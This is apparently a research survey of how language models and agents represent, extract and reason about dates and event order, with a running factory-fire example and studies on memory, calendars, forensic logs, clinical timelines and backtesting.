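Models can represent the current year in two inconsistent ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year a model gives when asked for the current year with the year at which it switches from "there was" to "there is" or "there will be". They told a small model, OLMo2-1B, that the current year was a given year from 1900 to 2250. After training with such instructions, it gave the right year about 95% of the time, but switched tense at the right year only about 2% of the time. When told that it was 1988, for example, it gave 1988 as the current year but still switched tense at 2022.

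Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year correctly, but its verb tense matched for only 53% of the years. Editing the model's weights could move the switch in tense to within six years of the target, but it barely changed the stated year.

A model that receives the factory documents with the instruction "Today is 1 May 2026" may therefore repeat that date correctly and still treat March 2026 as the future in some respects. The researchers tested sentence completions, so it is unknown whether this leads to wrong dates in a chronology.

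### How tokenizers split dates

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can cut a date in awkward places. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 27 October 1606 written as "10271606". OLMo's tokenizer splits it neatly into 10, 27, 16 and 06. Llama 3's produces 102, 716 and 06, which mixes the month with the day and the day with the year. Qwen's makes every digit a separate token.

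One study scored how badly each tokenizer broke up dates and compared this with how well six models answered questions about them. Accuracy tended to be lower when dates were split more (a correlation of −0.61), with drops of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates. This doesn't prove that the splitting caused the errors, because dates in the distant past or future are also rarer in training data. Qwen2.5-7B splits dates more than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it scored higher on average (57% versus 50%).

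Models can also reassemble the pieces of a date. The researchers fitted probes to tell whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy by layer 4 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, but not until layer 12 of 24 in the 0.5-billion-parameter version. They conclude that larger models do this earlier, but that didn't hold for dates from 2010 to 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter model needed 17 layers and the 1.5-billion-parameter one needed 16.

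In Bhatia and colleagues' multilingual tests, the correlation between splitting and accuracy on date arithmetic varied widely by language, from −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic to only −0.17 in English. Hausa has far less training text, and a tokenizer may split even the name of a month, such as "Oktoba", into three pieces. These correlations call for some caution because the published scores for OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B are identical in all five languages, which looks like a copying error, and Qwen 3 14B scored less than half as much as the much smaller Qwen 3 4B.

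### Which errors do these mechanisms explain?

Splitting may contribute to arithmetic errors with compact or unfamiliar dates, especially in languages with little training text. It probably doesn't cause errors with the factory reports, which are in English and use dates like "12 March 2026", with spaces between the day, month and year.

The position signal could help explain why models follow the order in which events are told, but nobody has tested this. It probably isn't the main cause of the errors that Sakhawat and colleagues found with flashbacks, since their stories were short and the head that Pink and colleagues identified matters less in short texts. It is a more plausible cause of errors when a prompt contains hundreds of pages of reports. Researchers could test this by removing the signal while a model answers questions about a long story with flashbacks and checking whether the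 model makes fewer mistakes.

When a model gives a fact from the wrong period, such as a law that had already been replaced, the fault may lie in one of the two routes from a year to a fact. Finding the fault would require repeating the experiments on questions the model gets wrong.

Some errors can be explained without a special mechanism for time. Examples include the mistakes GPT-5 makes when it sorts presidents with minimal reasoning, and the dates a model invents because its prompt or training encouraged guessing.

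None of these studies examined why a model treats two reports of one fire as two fires, or why it dates an event by when it was reported. Researchers could investigate the second error with the blocking method that Niwa and colleagues used. They would take a model that dates the valve failure to 2 April, stop later tokens from drawing information from the date at the top of report C, and check whether the answer changes to January. As a control, they would block a piece of text of the same length elsewhere in the report.

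## Which methods make dates and orderings more reliable?

Of the methods already described, splitting extraction into stages and giving a model a reasoning budget improved results, but making its answers consistent and training small models to abstain were much less successful. Other methods fix one step, such as converting words into dates or finding evidence from the right period.

### Converting words into dates with rules

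A rule-based tagger finds temporal expressions with hand-written patterns and converts them with hand-written rules. The best known is HeidelTime, which Strötgen and Gertz introduced in 2010. It would convert "Tuesday night" in report A roughly like this:

1. A pattern for a weekday followed by a part of the day matches "Tuesday night".
2. Lookup tables translate "Tuesday" into a day of the week and "night" into the standard code TNI.
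3. The expression could mean the Tuesday before or after the report date, so the program checks the tense of the verb. "Broke out" is in the past, so it looks backwards.
4. It counts back from Thursday 12 March 2026 to the nearest Tuesday and outputs 2026-03-10TNI.

HeidelTime takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same sentence and report date. In *A Modular Approach for Multilingual Timex Detection and Normalization*, Escribano, Rigau and Agerri (2023) tested it on 138 expressions from English news, and it gave the reference value for 74.6% of them. TimeNorm, which parses each expression with a grammar, got 79.0%, but it received the expressions already marked, while HeidelTime had to find them.

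HeidelTime's main problem was finding the expressions. In 22 of its 35 errors, it missed the expression or marked the wrong words. It gave the reference value for 103 (89%) of the 116 expressions it marked correctly, and three of the remaining 13 errors were different notations for the same value, such as one decade and ten years.

Some of the misses are by design, because HeidelTime's rules skip expressions they can't convert, such as "the day". For a chronology, leaving out an expression is usually better than giving it a wrong date. Escribano and colleagues also tried finding the expressions with a neural network and converting them with TimeNorm. On English news, this raised the F1 for finding expressions from 90.7 to 93.5, but the F1 for finding and converting them rose only from 78.1 to 79.7 at best.

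Rules written for edited news fail more often on other text. *TweeTime* (2016) gives examples of errors on Twitter caused by spellings such as "2day" and by missing rules. HeidelTime's standard rules also don't suit hospital notes, according to *Normalization of Relative and Incomplete Temporal Expressions in Clinical Narratives* (2015). The researchers adapted the rules and trained classifiers to choose the date each relative expression is counted from, such as the admission date, the discharge date or an earlier date in the note. In one example, the system adds six days to the date of an operation and gets 22 September 2007.

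That approach works only if the right starting day is in the same note. It could not date the warning in report B, because the date of the fire is in report A.

### Letting code do the arithmetic

A newer approach uses a neural network to interpret the words and ordinary code to calculate the dates. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a system in which the network finds a phrase such as "within five weeks" and links it to an instruction, and fixed code then counts from the date of the visit. A wrong date comes from either a wrong phrase or a wrong conversion, and a person can check both without running the network again.

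Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *TReMu*, had the language model write the code. Their system first summarizes each session of a long conversation and attaches a date to each event, which keeps the day of the event separate from the day somebody mentioned it. To answer a question, the model retrieves the relevant memories and writes a short Python program. The system runs the program, and the model uses the result to choose an answer. For the regulator's warning, the program could be a single line:

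`date(2026, 3, 10) - timedelta(weeks=3)`

The result is 17 February. Ge and colleagues tested the system on 600 multiple-choice questions about long artificial conversations. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024:

| Method | All questions | When did it happen? | Which came first? | How long between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, direct answer | 29.8 | 18.2 | 58.8 | 30.3 |
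| Whole conversation, step-by-step reasoning | 61.7 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 49.1 |
| Dated memories, step-by-step reasoning | 71.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 58.5 |
| Dated memories and code (TReMu) | 77.7 | 84.5 | 81.4 | 68.4 |

Asking the model to reason step by step accounts for two thirds of the rise from 29.8% to 77.7% that the paper's abstract highlights. Dated memories add about ten points and code adds about six, or possibly only five, because the scores by question type in the third row imply an overall score of 72.8%. Code helps most with calculating the time between two events, which requires the most arithmetic, and hardly helps with dating a single event.

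Code helped weaker models less, adding 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With code, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at identifying which event came first fell from 59.8% to 46.1%. Current models with a reasoning budget make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so code would probably add less for them too.

The published precision and recall for unanswerable questions show which kinds of errors remained. With GPT-4o, TReMu got 134 of the 600 questions wrong. In 69 of these, it chose "unanswerable" although the conversation contained the answer. In 26, it answered a question that had no answer, and in the other 39 it picked a wrong option. GPT-4o-mini chose "unanswerable" for about 356 questions, although only 112 were unanswerable.

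The extra work is mostly additional requests to the model. It has to summarize every session in advance, and each question then takes separate requests to retrieve memories, write the program and choose the answer. Sometimes the program doesn't run and the model has to rewrite it, though Ge and colleagues found that this was rare.

Code also can't correct the dates it starts from. If the memory has the wrong date for the valve failure, such as 2 April, a program will miscount the days between the failure and the fire even though its arithmetic is correct. Code can't resolve ambiguous phrases either. When somebody says on a Tuesday that an event happened "last Monday", they may mean the day before or eight days before. Ge and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask which day was meant.

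### Searching the right period

An agent's memory may contain hundreds of family dinners, and a search by meaning can't distinguish between them. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TIDER, a method that first works out the period a question refers to. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, takes as input the question and the 30 most relevant entries in a timeline of the agent's memories. It outputs whether the question depends on time and, if so, one or more date ranges.

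The system then searches by meaning and by date, merges the results, and ranks each memory by

score = d × (similarity + b)

Here b is 0.3 if the memory's dates overlap a window and 0 if they don't. The factor d is 1 for memories up to 14 days outside the nearest window. Beyond that, it falls by 0.05 a day to a minimum of 0.3. A memory inside the window with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.9, while one from two months away with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.24.

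Sheng and colleagues trained the small model with reinforcement learning. A correct final answer accounts for 45% of the reward. The rest depends on whether the model identified that time mattered, how well its time windows matched the dates of the evidence, and how much of that evidence the search found. Rewarding only the final answer would also reinforce answers that were correct by luck but based on evidence from the wrong period.

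TIDER was tested on 408 LifeBench questions about the simulated lives of two people and on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. GPT-5-mini wrote the LifeBench answers and GPT-4o-mini the LoCoMo answers.

| Method | LifeBench | LoCoMo, all questions | LoCoMo, questions about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 51.8% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| TiMem | 17.7% | 75.3% | 77.6% |
| NeSTR | 52.7% | 73.5% | 66.6% |
| TIDER | 61.5% | 79.0% | 71.7% |

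A more direct comparison uses the same memories and changes only the search. Searching by meaning alone scored 52.2% on LifeBench, so TIDER's search adds about nine points. Both searches passed 20 memories to GPT-5-mini. Passing 100 from the meaning-only search raised its score to 57.7%, so retrieving more memories achieves part of the same gain more simply.

TIDER did worse than TiMem on LoCoMo's questions about time. Its windows covered 94% of the relevant dates on LifeBench but only 76% on LoCoMo. The small model had trained on LifeBench histories of eight other people and on no data from LoCoMo. When given the correct windows, TIDER scored 79.1% on LoCoMo's questions about time, slightly above TiMem.

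Training took a little over 100 hours on two A100 chips. The search by time adds 0.41 seconds per question, which is short compared with the several seconds GPT-5-mini takes to answer.

Sheng and colleagues also had a language model classify the cause of every wrong answer on LifeBench.

| Cause | TIDER | NeSTR |
|---|---|---|
| Related evidence from the wrong time | 107 | 119 |
| No relevant evidence found | 27 | 38 |
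| Only part of the evidence found | 5 | 2 |
| Enough evidence, wrong conclusion | 18 | 31 |
| All wrong answers | 157 | 190 |

One question was about the trouble a woman ran into in March 2025. The answer was that construction had stopped on an apartment she had bought, and TIDER found the messages about it. NeSTR instead returned a scam at a café in January, and Mem0 returned a problem with a neighbour's dog in July.

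Evidence from the wrong time still accounts for two thirds of TIDER's errors, and TIDER made only 12 fewer such errors than NeSTR. Better time windows would not remove many more, because supplying the correct windows raised the LifeBench score by only 1.7 points. This error category also includes outdated facts and plans mistaken for completed events, and a plan can fall inside the correct window.

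Searching by time also depends on earlier steps having dated the memories correctly. Suppose an agent files the valve failure under 2 April, and somebody asks what went wrong in January. The memory would lie 61 days outside the January window, so the ranking would multiply its similarity by 0.3. A search by meaning alone might have found it.

### Training on the order of events

Another approach is to teach a model temporal relations in the hope that its timelines improve. Song, Akhter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal reasoning for timeline summarisation in social media*. They built a dataset, NarrativeReason, from 30 news articles, with 19,614 questions about how pairs of events are related in time. The questions cover all the annotated relations between the 668 events, not just isolated pairs.

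A "teacher" model was trained on these questions. A small "student" model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, then learned both to write news timelines and to imitate the teacher's internal activations and outputs. The student then summarized 30 timelines of posts from TalkLife, a mental-health support network. An automatic score measured how consistent each summary was with the posts.

| Version | Consistency with the posts |
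|---|---|
| Student of a Phi teacher trained on temporal relations | 0.438 |
| Student of a Llama 3 teacher trained on temporal relations | 0.424 |
| Student of a Llama 3 teacher trained on timelines instead | 0.330 |
| Student of an untrained Llama 3 teacher | 0.332 |
| Phi with one example in the prompt, no training | 0.412 |
| Phi trained on timelines only | 0.184 |
| Phi trained on temporal relations only | 0.141 |

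Temporal relations evidently made the teacher more useful, since the Llama 3 teachers without them produced much worse students. But the best student scored only 0.026 higher than an untrained Phi given one example, which takes almost no effort. Training Phi on either dataset alone made it much worse, so much of a good teacher's benefit may have come from preventing that decline.

Two clinical psychology students also rated the summaries for factual consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave the student model taught by the trained Llama 3 a 3.83, compared with 3.58 for Llama 3 and 2.90 for Phi without an example. They did not rate Phi with an example, the alternative that needs the fewest resources. Neither the ratings nor the automatic score measured dates or order separately, so the study doesn't show that either became more accurate in the timelines.

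### Do extraction skills carry over?

A system that works on short news items may fail on a hospital record or a long report. In October 2026, Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, using six open models and seven kinds of prompt. The models only had to find the words that name times and events, not date or order anything.

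The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025, when given a prompt that included examples and asked for explanations. The last column gives the scores for RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that the researchers trained on labelled news sentences.

| Input | Qwen3, times | Qwen3, events | RoBERTa, times |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Words altered by a program | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
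| Sentences altered by GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Whole news articles | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Clinical notes | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The small trained model was better on ordinary news and much worse on clinical notes. Qwen3's ability to find times carried over well to every kind of input, but its ability to find events did not. When the task was to find both together, the same prompt scored 0.62, while a prompt with examples alone scored 0.82, so the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the change in the task.

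The models missed 67% to 80% of the events in clinical notes. Some of these misses must come from differences in labelling. The annotators counted "the floor" and "the hospital" as events, which a model that has seen only news examples would have little reason to do. Qwen3 scored 0.43 on clinical events with instructions alone but 0.27 with news examples alone, which suggests that it learned the wrong conventions from the examples.

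Systems that extract dates and event orderings were already losing accuracy in unfamiliar domains before language models of this kind. In *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application*, Su, Howard and Bethard (2025) cite a 2017 competition on clinical text in which scores on most tasks fell by about 20 points when systems moved to a different medical domain. They also found that 20 of the 32 datasets they reviewed came mainly from news. Anyone who wants a chronology from other material, such as maintenance logs, should therefore test the system on that material first.

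### Attaching evidence to every date

These methods can be combined into a procedure that gives the evidence for each date. Studies have tested several parts of the version below, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure.

1. For each event, the model copies the supporting passage word for word, and a program checks that the passage appears in the document.
2. The model marks the temporal expression and states what it counts from, which may be the report date, another event or nothing.
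3. Code calculates the earliest and latest possible dates. It dates the fire before the warning, because the warning depends on the fire.
4. The model records any order that the passages state or imply but the dates don't show.
5. A person or a second request to the model checks whether each passage supports the stated reason. If it doesn't, the date stays open.

If the model received the four factory documents on 1 May 2026, the result would look like this:

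| Event | Supporting passage | Report date | Event interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve failure | C: "a valve had failed in January" | 2 April | 1–31 January | Year taken from the report date |
| Warning | B: "three weeks before the fire" | 16 March | 14–20 February | 21 days before the fire, give or take three |
| Fire | A: "on Tuesday night" | 12 March | Night of 10–11 March | Last Tuesday before the report |
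| Inspection report released | C: "released on Monday" | 2 April | 30 March | Last Monday before the report |
| Inspection | C: "An inspection report released on Monday" | 2 April | 1 January – 30 March | After the failure it found, before the release |
| Valve replacement | Memo: "after the inspection" | None | 1 January – 1 May | After the inspection, before the model received the memo |

Because some of these intervals overlap, the system would separately store that the inspection came after the valve failure but before both the release of the inspection report and the valve replacement. The last row also needs a warning that the memo may concern a different valve or inspection.

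This record makes several earlier errors easier to catch. If the model proposes 2 April for the valve failure, code can reject the date because the month in the passage is January. If the model counts three weeks back from 16 March, the reason will show that it started from the report date instead of the fire, as in the passage. An invented date for the replacement would have no temporal expression to support it.

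Corrections also become easier. If the newspaper behind report A later corrects the time of the fire to Monday night, code can change the warning's date to 13–19 February without the model rereading anything.

Records with the right fields can still contain wrong or vague information. When Ge and colleagues built their test questions, they had GPT-4o record each event's original words, its relative time expression and its date, and leave the date empty if it couldn't work one out. They still found wrong dates and vague expressions such as "the other day" in the questions, and had to review every question by hand.

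The procedure requires more output for every event and another request for every check. It also can't recover an event that the model missed. A fair test would run one model on the same documents with and without the extra fields, then count both the wrong dates and the events left undated. If the test counted only wrong dates, the procedure could appear to reduce errors just by dating fewer events.

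## What goes wrong when an agent acts on an inferred sequence?

A wrong date in a chronology does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent may rely on it within seconds, because the same program that works out the sequence can also send an email, close a work order or restart a machine. If the factory's owner gave an agent those powers after the fire, different mistakes about time would lead it to different wrong actions.

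| Mistake | In the factory case | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| It places a cause after its effect | It dates the regulator's warning to 16 March, when report B came out | Tell the insurer that nobody had warned the company before the fire |
| It takes an outdated state as current | It relies on a note from December that the valve is sound | Restart the production line |
| It records a plan as done | It stores "the company will replace the valve on Friday" as a replacement | Close the work order |
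| It uses later information to judge an earlier moment | It knows from report C that the valve failed in January | Blame a manager for ignoring in February a fault that inspectors may have found in March |

Closing the work order could also create false evidence, because the agent or a colleague may cite the closed order a month later as proof that the company replaced the valve.

The actions in the table are hypothetical. Researchers have measured several of the underlying mistakes, mostly with invented conversations and prepared logs, and in a few cases they have also measured what the agent does next. None of the studies described here documents a real case of harm caused by a wrong sequence.

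### Outdated facts in memory

Many agents look up their notes by similarity of meaning, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system converts each note and each question into a list of numbers and gives the model the notes closest to the question. This process doesn't favour current facts over old ones. If a service moves from port 8000 to port 8080, the old and new notes match the question "Which port does it use?" about equally well.

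*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, in this situation. Each of the 90 scenarios gives two statements that differ in a single value, such as a session timeout of 1,800 seconds and then of 3,600, and asks for the current value. The statements contain no dates and no words like "old" or "new". The model answered once with permission to decline and once without.

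| What changed | Scenarios | Outdated answers, could decline | Outdated answers, had to answer | Right answers, had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and settings in code | 30 | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 5% | 35% | 65% |
| Software versions | 20 | 5% | 15% | 85% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 30% | 35% | 65% |

The model gave the outdated value in 29 of the 90 scenarios when it had to answer. The first row adds up to more than 100% because another small model graded the answers and evidently counted at least one as both right and outdated.

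A model that can't tell which note is newer should be wrong about half the time, so these rates are better than chance. Software versions were the easiest, presumably because the higher number is usually the newer one. The results show how often a model errs when its memory hides dates, but not how well it would use dates if it had them. Yadav did not test the obvious alternative of attaching the storage date to each note and telling the model to prefer the latest.

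Yadav's remedy, MemStrata, reduces each note to a subject, a relation and a value. When a new note has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, the program marks the old note as ended and stops retrieving it. This lowered the rate of outdated answers to between 0 and 3%. Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata, and the scenarios suit the program because their sentences are so regular. It detected about 97% of the changes in them, but only about 44% of a set of more natural contradictions.

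Similarity alone was not enough for this matching, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, statements that contradicted an earlier one were slightly more similar to it than statements that rephrased it (0.812 against 0.800).

MemStrata's rule is risky for a chronology because it treats the most recently stored fact as the current one. Suppose the factory's agent stores a note on 20 April that the valve is new and working. On 21 April, somebody uploads an old inspection sheet that describes the valve as faulty. The rule would retire the correct note and keep the outdated sheet. Treating the storage date as the date of the fact is the same error as dating an event by when its report was published. Yadav acknowledges that storage order is only a proxy for time, and leaves the use of real dates to later work.

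### What a rewritten note leaves out

The wording of a fact can suggest how long it will hold. "I am working at Corvida" may describe a temporary job, while "I work at Corvida" sounds more permanent. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested whether this difference survives consolidation, the step in which a memory system rewrites a conversation as short notes. They gave models pairs of invented statements that differed only in verb form.

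In 210 of 381 pairs, the three main models changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement as it was. They never changed "works" to "is working" while leaving the other statement alone. The same one-way change appeared in all 11 models tested and in three released memory systems. One of these systems, mem0, also dropped more explicit hints that a fact was temporary. It cut "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes and "for now" from 91 of 128, leaving only a date in most cases.

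The loss was less frequent in statements from existing collections of conversations, some of them real. Each of the three main models flattened between 5 and 9 of these 27 to 29 statements. Results from the invented sentences may therefore overstate how often the loss happens in practice.

A flattened note is true when the system writes it, but it can cause trouble months later, when another model has to decide whether to rely on it. Panthi and colleagues gave models a note, a request from the user and two tools, one that carried out the request using the remembered fact and one that first asked the user to confirm the fact. The table shows how often each model acted without asking, across 291 pairs of notes.

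| Model and age of the note | "Works" | "Is working" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6, 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The researchers set the age of the notes separately for each model to keep either tool from dominating, so comparing rows with different ages would be misleading. The difference for DeepSeek was not statistically significant, and Kimi's was in the opposite direction. The verb had no effect on three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked.

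Losing one small word could lead GLM-5.2, at least, to take many more actions without confirmation. Panthi and colleagues counted these actions but didn't measure how many would have been wrong. They also didn't test whether people hear "is working" as temporary.

Telling the writing model to preserve tense and aspect is an unreliable fix, since it eliminated the problem in GPT-5.6 Luna but made it worse in two other models. Keeping the user's own words beside the rewritten fact worked better in an exploratory test. With ordinary notes, GLM-5.2 acted on only the "works" version in 23 pairs and only the "is working" version in 19, so the distinction had almost vanished. With records that included the original words, those counts were 113 and 18. The supporting passages in the factory chronology would help an agent in the same way. If an engineer says the plant "is running on a borrowed valve",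 the agent should be able to find that sentence again, even if its summary says the plant runs on one.

### Deciding when to check again

An agent also has to judge how much time has passed since it last looked something up. Suppose it books a flight and the user later asks whether the booking went through. The agent can answer from the conversation if only a minute has passed, but after three weeks it should check, because the airline may have changed the flight.

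*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test built from 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differ only in the delay before the last question. The topics range from published specifications, which rarely change, to stock prices. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool to check again. The researchers tested models only on the 3,016 cases where people clearly preferred one option, and discarded the other 2,576.

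The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (share re-checked when people wanted a check + share answered directly when people wanted that)

A model scores 50% if it always checks or never checks. None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of each conversation then looked identical.

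Timestamps made most models check more often, both when people thought they should and when people thought it was unnecessary. The models also checked more in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. Alibaba's Qwen3 models included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their written reasoning traces, so they mostly did not use the timestamps they had when deciding whether to check.

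All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on this test. Giving o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, examples of when to check raised their scores considerably, but the same prompt hardly helped most other models. Training small open models on part of the test set greatly improved their scores. Because the test measures agreement with human preferences, we can't infer from a low score how often the agent's answer would have been out of date.

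### Plans that change

A calendar agent works with planned events, which may never happen. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tests whether agents can keep a user's timetable up to date by reading the user's chats. The model receives messages in batches and must add, change or delete events. In the chats, people propose meetings, move them, leave details open and drop them. Another language model wrote the chats to match a known schedule, which provides the correct answers.

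| | Events fully right | Timetables fully right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.3% | 26.7% |
| People | 94.4% | 90.5% |

An event counts as correct only if its time, place and participants are all correct, so many of these failures have nothing to do with time. Two of the published errors involve time. In one, somebody suggests a fitness class on Thursday in a conversation dated Monday, 15 December 2025, and Qwen3-32B put it in the calendar for Friday the 19th. Li and colleagues found such weekday errors in Qwen3-32B but none in GPT-5.1, and they suggest giving weaker models a calendar tool.

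The other error concerns a book club that would meet on Friday at a time still to be decided. The prompt told the model to enter only the date in such cases, but the model, apparently GPT-5.1, entered nothing, so the user would get no reminder of the meeting. The uncertainty was much milder than in the factory case, since only the hour was missing and the calendar format allowed entries without one.

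Models also edited the timetable when nothing had changed. GPT-5.1 did so in 24.0% of the batches that required no edit, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 96.5%. Chats about failed attempts to arrange something caused many unnecessary edits. Cancellations were difficult too, because people seldom announce them outright. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 38.4% of its deletions, and GPT-5.1 in 77.1%. In another common error, a user says that he won't attend an event, and the model removes his name from the list of participants but leaves the event in his calendar.

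The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent mistakes a plan for something that has already happened. None of the studies described here measures how often that mistake leads an agent to close a task too early.

### Reconstructing an attack from logs

After a computer break-in, investigators work out what the attacker did from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, programs and network connections. The order of events affects what they repair. If an agent places the theft of a password after the login that used it, the agent will look for another way the attacker could have got in and may leave the real one open.

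In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of log entries to search and asked for the attacker's steps in order, with evidence for each. The 69 cases come from 23 sets of logs, each in a version with only the core evidence, one with some unrelated activity, and a much fuller one. The best of six model configurations succeeded on only 39.6% of the 849 steps.

Log entries normally have times, but some in this test do not, and the agent's tool for checking order works only within a single log. The agent must therefore work out the order of entries from different logs itself.

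Smaller models often found the right entries and then left them out of their answers. Larger models got further, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for these models was putting the evidence in order. The average scores for each stage fit that conclusion only loosely. On the longest attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 to 0.97 for order, but 0.53 to 0.81 for grouping log entries into the right steps. This may be because a step fails if a single neighbour is out of place, which would make order look worse in a count of failed steps than in an average.

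*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the effect of a wrong order more cleanly. It scores each multi-step reconstruction twice, once without regard to order and once for whether the steps follow the right sequence of time and cause. An agent that finds every step but puts them in the wrong order would do well on the first score and badly on the second. However, only 132 of the 450 attacks have more than one step, and just ten belong to the hardest group. A language model does the grading, and another model wrote the reference answers, which a third model and then security experts checked.

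Chen and colleagues also propose a system that checks a sequence by replaying the attacker's presumed steps on isolated machines and revising the ones that don't work. An order in which the attacker uses a password before stealing it should fail. But if two steps don't depend on each other, they will run in either order, so a successful replay can't show which order happened.

In forensic work on a single computer, an ordinary program can extract the timeline before a language model reads it. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) staged some web searches and a software installation on a Windows 11 machine, then used Plaso to extract a timeline. They gave about 2,000 lines of it to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Real forensic timelines often have millions of lines.

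ChatGPT did well mainly when the researchers gave it substantial help. Giving it a list of keywords raised the score of its report on suspicious events from 0.147 to 0.945 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Its score for combining low-level entries into events such as "last shutdown" rose from 0.077 to 0.999 when it only had to run a program written to do this.

BLEU compares wording, so these scores don't measure whether a model can recover a sequence that the timeline doesn't already supply. Studiawan and colleagues want investigators to stay involved, which is practical in their set-up because ChatGPT writes Python code that an experienced investigator can read. None of the three security and forensic studies examines the effects of a wrong reconstruction in a real investigation, so we can only reason about the harm it would do.

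### Cancer treatment timelines

Doctors choose a cancer patient's next treatment based partly on earlier ones, which may be recorded across many notes by different people. An agent that misplaces a drug in the sequence could conclude that a tumour grew despite the drug, when the patient had not yet started it. This risk is plausible, but the published tests evaluate only the timeline, not the decisions an agent makes from it.

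The main tests are the ChemoTimelines shared tasks of 2024 and 2025, in which several teams ran their systems on the same data. Each system had to produce a timeline of chemotherapy for each patient, where every entry has a drug, a date and a relation such as "begins on" or "ends on". A program then compared this timeline with an annotated reference timeline.

*Overview of the 2024 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction* (Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning smaller language models gave the best results by a wide margin. Fine-tuning also did well in 2025, when Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried several approaches to the harder version of the task, which starts from raw notes. Their best official score, 0.678, came from a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B (*UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025*).

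In all of their systems, a language model extracted the chemotherapy events from one note at a time, and an algorithm then normalized the dates and merged the events into one timeline for the patient. The model did no date arithmetic, but it also never processed two notes together, so it couldn't use one to correct what it extracted from the other.

The relaxed scoring rules in ChemoTimelines' *Chemotherapy Treatment Timelines Extraction* are looser than a doctor might want. A date can count as correct if only the month or only the year matches, or if it falls within the right treatment period. If the reference has a patient starting Taxol in March 2013 and stopping in September, a system gets credit for placing the drug on 17 June.

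That is fair, because the patient was on Taxol in June. But suppose a patient developed a rash on 10 March. Whether Taxol could have caused it depends on whether the first dose was on 2 March or 20 March, and scoring by month treats those dates as equal. A timeline could therefore score well without giving the doctor the date needed to judge whether Taxol could have caused the rash.

These competitions check a system's output against annotated timelines. In a clinic, somebody would have to check the entries against the patient's notes, which takes time the system was supposed to save. The published descriptions don't report any patients harmed by a wrong timeline, but they also don't describe doctors using the timelines to treat anyone.

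### Forecasts that already know the outcome

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past to see how well it would have worked. Its results are misleading if the method uses information that nobody had at the time, a problem called look-ahead bias. Language models are especially prone to it because their training data may include the outcome.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model predicts whether a share will rise or fall and is right 52% of the time when it has to forecast. In a backtest, it remembers the outcome in a fifth of the cases. Its apparent accuracy would be

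0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 52% = 61.6%

An investor who relied on the 61.6% would get 52% in real trading.

The easiest defence is an instruction such as "use only information from before 2016". To follow it, the model must determine when each relevant fact became available, identify those that came too late and keep them from affecting its forecast. This requires a good chronology, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran their sorting experiments to test whether models have one.

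The chronology has to include report dates as well as event times. Dating an event by its report is a mistake in an accident inquiry, but the report date is often the one that matters in a backtest. For example, a backtest might have a model predict how shares in the factory's owner would move after 13 March 2026. The regulator issued its warning in February, but the public learned of it only on 16 March. A model that uses the warning is using information that was not yet public at the cutoff, even if it dates the warning correctly.

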